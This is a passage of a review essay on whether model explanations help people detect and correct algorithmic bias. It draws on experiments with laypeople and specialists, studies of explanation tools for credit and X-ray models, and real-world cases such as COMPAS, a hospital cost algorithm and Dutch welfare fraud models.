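The explanations didn't help people judge correctly. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time. Participants were right 59% of the time without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant.

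The explanations did change whom people misclassified. Without them, people mistook 41% of the female professors and 22% of the male professors for teachers, a gap of 19 percentage points. Explanations that used gendered words cut this gap to about 10 points, while those that used job-related words widened it. The gap narrowed with gendered words because people mistook fewer female professors and more male professors for teachers.

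People who gave the model the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. But among people who saw gendered words, the ratio of good overrides to bad ones was the same however fair they thought the model was. Gallaga found in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations than people who saw job-related words.

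Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the goal. An employer who wants errors to fall equally on women and men would prefer the gendered words, at least for the cases in this experiment. But this would rely on people's suspicion of the word "she", which would disappear if the developers retrained the model on less obvious proxies.

### Professionals who oversee a biased system

People who make such decisions for a living might be more alert. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) reports an experiment on this question by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the Commission's summary, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair.

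The professionals followed the AI's recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). If they had recognised the discriminatory recommendations, they should have rejected more of them. The fair AI led to less gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The quality of the recommendations therefore mattered more than the professionals' ability to spot bad ones.

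The experiment compared fair with biased recommendations rather than explained with unexplained ones, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped. It does show that people with experience in banking or recruitment can still miss discrimination when they review cases one at a time. This is unsurprising, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not the model refuses women more often.

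### Showing people the differences between groups

If single cases conceal the pattern, researchers can instead show people how a model treats whole groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who decided whether to grant parole. In one condition they decided alone, in another they saw an AI's recommendations, and in a third they also saw a chart of how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts.

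They report that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts as well. But people made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. For someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time and judges m candidates from each group,

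expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / m)

With 4, 8 and 16 candidates per group, this comes to about 28, 20 and 14 points. The reported gaps are no larger, so they would not be unusual even if nobody had been biased in any condition. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers would affect the results, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that they would not.

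They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% is an average of individual percentages, each based on at most eight decisions. It cannot be the share across all refusals, because half the candidates had reoffended, so at 60% accuracy more than half of the refusals must have been correct.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, asked people to examine a system instead of making decisions with it. They built FairAware, a dashboard that gives each group four scores and a weighted total for how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies. Two scores compare how often the algorithm suggests vacancies to different groups, another measures how often similar candidates get the same result, and the last is a flip rate.

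The 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers in the study each chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and looked for the group that the algorithm treated worst. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically writing "gender" instead of "female", and the other 14 were wrong. The employees did no better than the job seekers.

Most participants succeeded without understanding the measures well. The median score on a test of how the dashboard worked rose only from 40% to 43% after about 17 minutes of use. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to find the right group, but people with higher test scores were not.

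People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those who were already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better but didn't score significantly higher on the test. This could matter if a company asks its staff to choose between measures or justify a system's results, because the most confident people may be wrong about what the numbers mean.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, found a similar mismatch. The study asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. One group got no explanation, and the others got a points-based formula, SHAP values or counterfactuals. People who saw counterfactuals felt better able to predict the result of a different application than the group without explanations, but they did worse, averaging 0.56 correct answers out of two compared with 0.78.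 The counterfactuals mentioned only the size and length of the loan, which may have drawn attention away from everything else. People who saw the formula did best, averaging 1.22.

An applicant who suspects discrimination has to work out how the algorithm would treat someone else. A counterfactual explanation can show applicants how to get a loan but leave them less able to predict how the algorithm would treat other people.

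### From crowd workers to auditors

The two studies gave people different tasks, so the 60% success rate with FairAware doesn't prove that group measures work better than explanations. Verheyden and colleagues asked people directly which group was worst off, and the dashboard's home page listed the three groups with the most bias. Goyal and colleagues first had people judge ten applicants without mentioning fairness, and then asked them to rate the model. In the university version, people had to rate the model's fairness between genders without seeing any applicant's gender.

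FairAware did not have a control group either. The researchers had deliberately built common biases into the data, including one based on gender, so some participants could have guessed "women" without looking at the scores. To compare the two approaches, researchers would have to show people the same models, some biased and some fair, and randomly assign each person to see explanations, group measures or both.

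Auditors would probably notice more than the crowd workers did, because they are looking for discrimination from the start, can spend days on one model, and are more likely to know that a women's college or a postcode can be a proxy. The results for human resources and banking staff are a reason not to assume this of every professional, though. Auditors also judge a model rather than individual applicants, so the finding that explanations make people copy biased recommendations is more relevant to loan officers.

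Two disclosures made explanations more useful in Goyal and colleagues' experiment: the result of an outcome test and a chart showing which universities were associated with women. An auditor with data on gender can produce both without any explanation of the model, and would use an explanation mainly to trace the gap in outcomes to certain universities. An auditor without that data would have only the explanation, and participants in that situation failed to notice the bias.

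These experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. Goyal and colleagues used only biased models, so no participant could mistake a fair model for a biased one. Schoeffer and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms could be a problem for auditors too. An auditor who judged models by whether their explanations mentioned gender would have called one of the study's two models unfair and the other fair, although both made the same recommendations for everyone in the experiment.

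## Do explanation tools help specialists find and correct bias?

Specialists who build or check models have advantages over crowd workers because they know how models tend to go wrong and can run further tests when something looks odd. But some of their tasks are much harder than others. A specialist at the bank may already suspect that the model uses the postcode list and want to confirm it. A specialist with no suspicions may hope that an explanation will raise one, which is the use Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. Once the bank knows about the postcode penalty, someone has to build a model without it that still predicts repayment.

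Explanation tools have been better at confirming suspected bias than at revealing bias that no one suspected. In the most detailed study of credit models, several tools correctly identified the inputs behind a gap between groups, but this did little to help anyone close the gap.

### Planted faults in X-ray models

To test whether a tool can find a fault, researchers need a model they know is faulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by altering the training images. One model had to sort X-rays of hands into five age categories. The researchers added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to the images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model could identify that category from the tag alone. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead. They also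 ran tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to images the model had placed in other categories and counting how often it switched to the tagged category. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% for every planted signal. This measure resembles a flip rate, with the tag in place of a protected attribute.

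Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of saliency map and two other methods. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a category depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

They scored the saliency maps by visual similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

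| Comparison | Useful score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of the same untagged image | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

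The first row shows that someone who suspects the tag can check a tagged image and see that the faulty model's map highlights it. But the normal model's maps also highlighted the tag, although that model did not use it, so an auditor who trusted them would wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. With the dog photographs, the normal model's maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81.

The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this situation. The scores are less conclusive, because for three of the methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But an engineer normally has no sound copy of the model to compare with.

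*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses this problem with a measure for comparing different types of explanation. The paper argues that some explanations do contain information about unknown faults, though often in a form that people cannot see. If so, a program that compares explanations might detect faults that a person looking at them would miss.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, and it detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those features. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, TCAV's results for the faulty and normal models looked alike. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, and TCAV did poorly at detecting it even when the researchers tested for it.

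These results help explain why earlier demonstrations looked more promising. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues point out that researchers in such cases often knew or suspected the fault beforehand.

### Searching with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

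| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, so Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective for finding unknown faults. Even without a warning, though, people who saw saliency maps or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the normal model's, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. A neutral rating wouldn't stop a bank from using a model, but it might prompt someone to run another test. The warning also had a drawback, since it lowered the normal model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who saw TCAV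 or only predictions.

Loan data may be easier to check than images because every input has a name, so a chart can draw attention to "postcode" even if the person reading it had never considered it. But if a model infers ethnicity from a combination of ordinary inputs, no single bar on the chart will look wrong, and the bias will be more like the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' images than the tag. They tested only images, but they cite similar work on text in which the results depended on the task and the planted signal. With the language models in *AuditBench*, varied prompting worked better than tools that read the models' internals.

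### How data scientists read the charts

A chart that explains a model accurately doesn't help someone who misreads it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each received census data from 1994, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and charts explaining the model. Six had a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five had SHAP charts of a more complicated model.

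The researchers had planted some common data faults. For instance, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. They asked each participant about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Only 4 of the 11 succeeded. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

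Another planted fault was that the data recorded education twice, under two names. The charts divided education's importance between the two, so each looked less important than education really was. Three people noticed this. An auditor could miss discrimination in the same way. If a lender's model draws on postcode, bank branch and previous address, the auditor could dismiss each as minor even if together they reveal an applicant's ethnicity.

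On average, participants identified about 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise. But they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This half had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to think it ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably for deployment, and few people mentioned any suspicions.

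Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis on a chart of a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a chart of the whole model. More than half misunderstood the single-prediction chart completely. Some expected the tools to check for social biases automatically, which neither tool does. One person concluded from the list of top features that ethnicity and gender bias had little effect on the model, although such a list can't rule out that other features act as proxies for ethnicity or gender. Another saw marital status at the top and asked whether a lender should approve married people and not single people, which is the kind of question Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped explanations would raise.

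People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants overall read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. However, the survey used fixed charts, so nobody could follow up a suspicion by testing the model.

### Finding the inputs behind a lending gap

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested tools that companies sell to lenders. They did the study at Stanford with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre in Washington. Seven companies took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They also tested their own versions of three free tools: SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

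Everyone examined the same four models, which predicted whether credit card applicants would default. Two were fairly simple: a logistic regression, which is a weighted formula much like the bank's, and a small neural network. The other two used hundreds of features from credit records. One was a large neural network and the other used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The records didn't include race, so the researchers estimated whether each person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They relied mainly on three measures:

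- Adverse impact ratio: the minority's approval rate divided by everyone else's. Lenders often aim for at least 0.8.
- Standardised mean difference: the gap between the groups' average predicted risk, divided by the standard deviation of all predictions. Zero means no gap.
- AUC, a measure of accuracy: the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random person who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

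The four models had adverse impact ratios of 0.66 to 0.81 and standardised mean differences of 0.55 to 0.57. These gaps are probably larger than those of models in real use, which lenders revise after testing them for fairness.

Six of the companies listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap in each model, and the researchers made lists with the free tools. To check a list, the researchers sampled extra applicants from the majority until both groups had the same distribution of a listed feature, such as past bankruptcies. If the feature contributed to the gap, equalizing it should shrink the gap more than equalizing a randomly chosen feature would.

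| How the tool chose features | Number of tools | How often a listed feature beat a random one | Average rise in adverse impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP importance and link to minority status | 6 | 98% | 0.17 |
| LIME or permutation importance, and link to minority status | 2 | 88% | 0.17 |
| No measure of importance | 3 | 19% | 0.06 |

A feature causes a gap only if the groups differ on it and the model relies on it. The successful tools accounted for both. One of the unsuccessful tools looked only for features that predict minority status, however little the lending model relied on them. The other two used a leave-one-out method, which alters one feature at a time and recalculates the gap.

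The best tools also gave fairly similar results. On average, any two shared nearly eight of their ten features for the simple models and nearly six for the complex ones. When the researchers grouped related features, such as different measures of late payment, the overlap for the complex models rose to nearly seven. This is more encouraging than the conflicts Krishna and colleagues found between explanations of single predictions.

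But this test changes more than the listed feature, because adding majority applicants with bankruptcies also adds people with missed payments and high debts. Blattner and Spiess therefore ran another test in which they changed only the ten listed features, each in the direction that should favour the minority. The standardised mean difference fell from 0.57 to 0.05 on average in the logistic regression, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 in the XGBoost model, where the adverse impact ratio also worsened from 0.63 to 0.51. The lists for the complex models described the gap well, but changing those features alone barely reduced it.

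### Why a gap survives when a proxy is removed

The lender in the earlier example deducts one point from applicants in listed postcodes, where 80% of group B and 20% of group A live. The deduction creates a gap of 0.6 points between the groups' average scores. Suppose people in those postcodes do repay less often.

The lender deletes the postcode and retrains the model. But it also knows which bank branch each applicant uses, and this matches the postcode flag for 90% of applicants in both groups. Using a listed branch now predicts a listed postcode, so training gives the branch a deduction of its own:

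new deduction = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points

Here 0.9 is the share of people using listed branches who live in listed postcodes, and 0.1 is the share among people using other branches. In group B, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of people use a listed branch, compared with 26% of group A. The new gap is

0.8 × (0.74 − 0.26) ≈ 0.38 points

Deleting the postcode has removed 36% of the gap and 36% of the variation in repayment that the postcode explained, so the lender's fairer scores predict repayment less accurately.

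With more substitutes, the lender gains even less. If five features each match the postcode flag for 90% of applicants, and their errors are unrelated, the retrained formula combines them and the gap returns to 0.54 points. Deleting one of the five then reduces the gap only to 0.53 points. A credit model with hundreds of overlapping features has many substitutes, so removing the few at the top of a list may achieve little.

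### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same purpose about as well but with smaller differences between groups. Five of the seven companies looked for such alternatives for Blattner and Spiess, or recommended how to find them. Two suggested dropping the features most responsible for these differences and retraining the model. One suggested giving some past borrowers more weight in training than others.

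The remaining approaches, including one built by the researchers, automated the search. The researchers' method trains the model to minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average predictions

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Raising λ step by step produces a series of models, each with a smaller gap and usually a larger error. This can adjust hundreds of features at once, so a substitute such as the bank branch can't simply take over from the postcode. One company combined this method with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's predictions and the first is penalised when the guesses are good. Another company tried many combinations of features and settings without using group data, leaving someone else to compare the resulting models for fairness.

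For the XGBoost model, the new training weights changed almost nothing. One of the two feature-dropping strategies reduced the gap but greatly lowered accuracy, and the other lowered accuracy without reducing the gap. All three automated searches did better. A lender that used the starting models and approved everyone with a predicted default risk below 20% would approve about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others, a ratio of 0.72. The fairest alternatives raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and other approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points, giving ratios of roughly 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88.

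Part of the largest improvement came from lending more freely to everyone, which a lender can also do by changing its threshold. The unaltered models reached an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 at thresholds of about 30% to 40%. The alternatives also approved more people who went on to default. Automated search generally raised the adverse impact ratio by about 10 percentage points and reduced AUC by about 2.5 points from around 0.87.

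Some of the study's error figures can't be right, because Blattner and Spiess report that the starting models wrongly refused 10% of majority applicants and that one alternative reduced this rate by 24 percentage points. The difference between search methods doesn't depend on these figures, since it also appears in the approval rates and AUC.

Dropping features sometimes helped. One company's own model became much fairer by the adverse impact ratio with little loss of accuracy, but it was less accurate to begin with and its standardised mean difference didn't improve. Dropping features also worked better for some versions of the logistic regression, partly because the researchers replaced those features with others.

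The alternatives found by automated search kept their advantage on new data with more minority applicants and a wider gap in default rates. When the companies had no group labels for the new data, achieving the same fairness lowered AUC by another 1 to 2 points. No method was best for every model and measure, and each tended to do best on the measure it targeted.

The comparison may be unfair to human specialists. The company that supplied the data had hidden many of the feature names, which made it hard to apply knowledge of lending, and the researchers followed the recommendations mechanically. A specialist might transform a feature instead of deleting it, as lenders already do when they use the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone. Blattner and Spiess conclude that explanations can complement a search for fairer models but not replace it. A lender may still want to know which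 features the new model uses, because a model with a good fairness ratio could rely on a feature the lender would be ashamed to defend.

An earlier version of the study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), also points to a way to check complex models without explaining them. Before a lender uses a model, a regulator could run it on various hypothetical groups of applicants, much as regulators stress-test banks. This would reveal gaps that appear only when the mix of applicants changes, though the regulator would have to choose which mixes to try.

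### Claims about fairness and the tools auditors use

Organisations often present explainability and fairness together. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also discussed fairness. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues identified seven typical claims about the connection in 175 articles, such as that explanations help people detect unfairness. Many of the claims were vague, were made without stating what fairness requires, or overstated what the methods could do. Deck and colleagues want researchers to specify which method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits.

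The credit study shows why the claim that SHAP helps with fair lending should specify the kind of help. There is good evidence that SHAP, combined with data on minority status, helps a lender trace a gap to groups of related features, but little evidence that the lender can fix the model by deleting those features.

The leave-one-out method was among the tools that usually did worse than picking features at random, yet Blattner and Spiess report that lenders widely use it with logistic regression. They add that it was common among lenders that adopted machine learning early, though its use may be declining. Beyond lending, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed 435 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025). They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but much less support for discovering harms or holding anyone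 accountable.

Much less evidence exists about how well professional auditors use explanations at work. Half of Adebayo and colleagues' participants had never trained a model, and Kaur and colleagues studied people who build models rather than people who audit them. In the credit study, the companies ran their own tools, so we can infer little from the results about how a bank's compliance officer or a regulator would interpret the output. An auditor who approaches every model with suspicion might do better than Kaur and colleagues' participants, but Adebayo and colleagues' warned participants were also suspicious, and most of the explanations still didn't lead them to reject the faulty model.

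## How was discrimination found in systems already in use?

People who investigate a system already in use don't know in advance whether it is biased, unlike researchers who plant a bias in an experiment and count how many people find it. Investigators also often struggle to get access to the system, and the amount of access they had differs in each of the following five cases. Four of the cases concern discrimination. The fifth concerns a medical danger in a model for pneumonia patients, and is included because a readable model exposed a fault that nobody was looking for.

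### COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the calculations secret. The scores draw on 137 questions, none of them about race, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*.

ProPublica's journalists analyzed the COMPAS algorithm without seeing its formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they filed a public records request for the scores that Broward County, Florida, had given defendants in 2013 and 2014, then matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth. For 7,214 defendants, they could compare the prediction with what happened over the next two years. They counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

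| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. But its higher-risk ratings were wrong slightly less often for Black defendants. Northpointe, now called equivant, argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica had used the wrong measures and wrongly found racial bias. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, Chouldechova's result means that COMPAS could not have equalised all three error rates.

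ProPublica also ran a regression to look for a link between race and high scores that other factors could not account for, as it explained in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score.

Such a link doesn't show what COMPAS computes, so Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Northpointe's documentation describes a score that falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. They looked at the lowest score at every age, which usually belonged to someone with no criminal record, so little besides age should have affected it. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead they fell by 0.056 points a year up to the age of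 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average than white defendants, so a regression that handles age badly can attribute the effect of youth to race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of age's effect from the COMPAS score, they could predict the remainder almost as well without race as with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

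Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the bands are crude and treat an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. Rudin and colleagues also lacked defendants' answers about work, education and drug use, which may act as proxies for race, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction. A published formula would have shown how COMPAS uses age and whether it uses proxies for race.

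The error rates could be calculated without knowing the formula, and they are valid regardless of who is right about the mechanism. Rudin and colleagues accept the figures but not the conclusion, because a model that used only age would be just as unfair by the same measure.

Secrecy also made it harder to contest individual scores. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who discovered an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. Because he didn't know the formula, he could not show that the error had affected his score.

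### The health algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these algorithms at a large hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and they knew what it was trained to predict and how ill the patients turned out to be.

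Researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. The developers had excluded race from the inputs.

The bias arose because the developers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict next year's medical costs. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, possibly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care or less trust in doctors. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

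Whether an outcome test detects this bias depends on which outcome it compares. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs instead of illness, the algorithm looked fair. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A developer who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups would have found nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

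The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training the algorithm on a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A readable model would probably not have exposed the problem. Its curves would have correctly shown how past diagnoses and bills raise a patient's expected costs. The fault was using costs to stand for need, and someone has to look outside the model to see that. Most of the industry openly predicted costs, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did so. Knowing this helped only once Obermeyer and colleagues had compared costs with patients' health.

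Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients a new algorithm predicted to be sickest.

### The pneumonia model

The asthma rule that Kim used to illustrate the safety problem comes from a mid-1990s project. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

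Another team member was training a less accurate model made of readable rules on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that nobody needed medical training to find this odd. The researchers raised it at their next meeting with doctors, who thought it reflected the extra care that asthma patients received.

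The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern as the rule model, since both were trained on the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell whether the networks had learned other mistakes, such as a similar one about pregnant women. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a generalised additive model that also took account of a few pairs of inputs to the records of 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

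Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive treatment explained these two patterns as well, but wanted doctors to investigate before anyone changed the model. An expert could then remove or redraw a misleading curve without retraining the rest of the model.

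Doshi-Velez and Kim had this kind of discovery in mind, since nobody had set out to test asthma. The fault was also easy to recognise, because it involved one clearly named input and the direction of its effect contradicted what everyone knew about asthma. Most people have no comparable expectation about how the number of addresses on file should affect a welfare application.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

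From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients in an average year. Some had to send in bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others. The model combined 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

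Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over both the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. But the file containing the charts accidentally included the training records, without names or addresses.

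The model had 500 decision trees, too many for a person to read, so the journalists ran it instead. They first compared how often it put different groups in the top tenth of scores. Then they tested for direct bias by changing one characteristic at a time, for example scoring every recipient once as a man and once as a woman.

- The model flagged recipients about 1.25 times as often when the journalists made them all women as when they made them all men.
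- It flagged them 2.2 times as often with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.
- It was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man, when the journalists changed several characteristics together.

The two kinds of test gave different results for gender. Women's actual scores were only 0.01 higher than men's on average, but changing gender alone raised a score by almost 0.02. Other differences between the women and men in the data, possibly in language skills, hid part of the direct bias.

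The list of inputs was useful even though the model was unreadable. About 20 inputs concerned language, so the journalists knew where to look for a proxy for ethnicity. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already named fluency in Dutch as an input that might lead to discrimination. But the journalists had to run the model to find out how large the effect was.

The journalists did not have the results of past investigations, so they couldn't calculate false positive or false discovery rates. They could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. Some of the altered recipient profiles may also have been unrealistic, although the journalists followed more than 130 rules to avoid impossible combinations, such as a childless person with two children.

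Rotterdam found bias in the model before Lighthouse Reports did. The city suspended the model in 2021, more than a year before it gave the journalists the model file, and said that its own assessments had uncovered bias it could not remove. The code contained a script for checking whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

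### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select new welfare applications for investigation. Investigations can be intrusive and delay payments, so wrongly selecting applicants may harm them even if they eventually receive their benefits.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model in the same family as Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the designers deliberately left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

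Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. Investigators had judged more than half of the past cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. The city also acknowledged that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned the investigators' biases.

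#### The first results

The city tested whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. The rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model imply the following, rounded to whole people:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Did not need investigating | 403 | 530 |
| False positive rate | 177 / 403 = 43.88% | 137 / 530 = 25.86% |
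| False discovery rate | 177 / 530 = 33.33% | 137 / 346 = 39.60% |

The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to face an investigation. But a flag was more likely to be mistaken if the applicant was Dutch, so an official who looked only at false discovery rates could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

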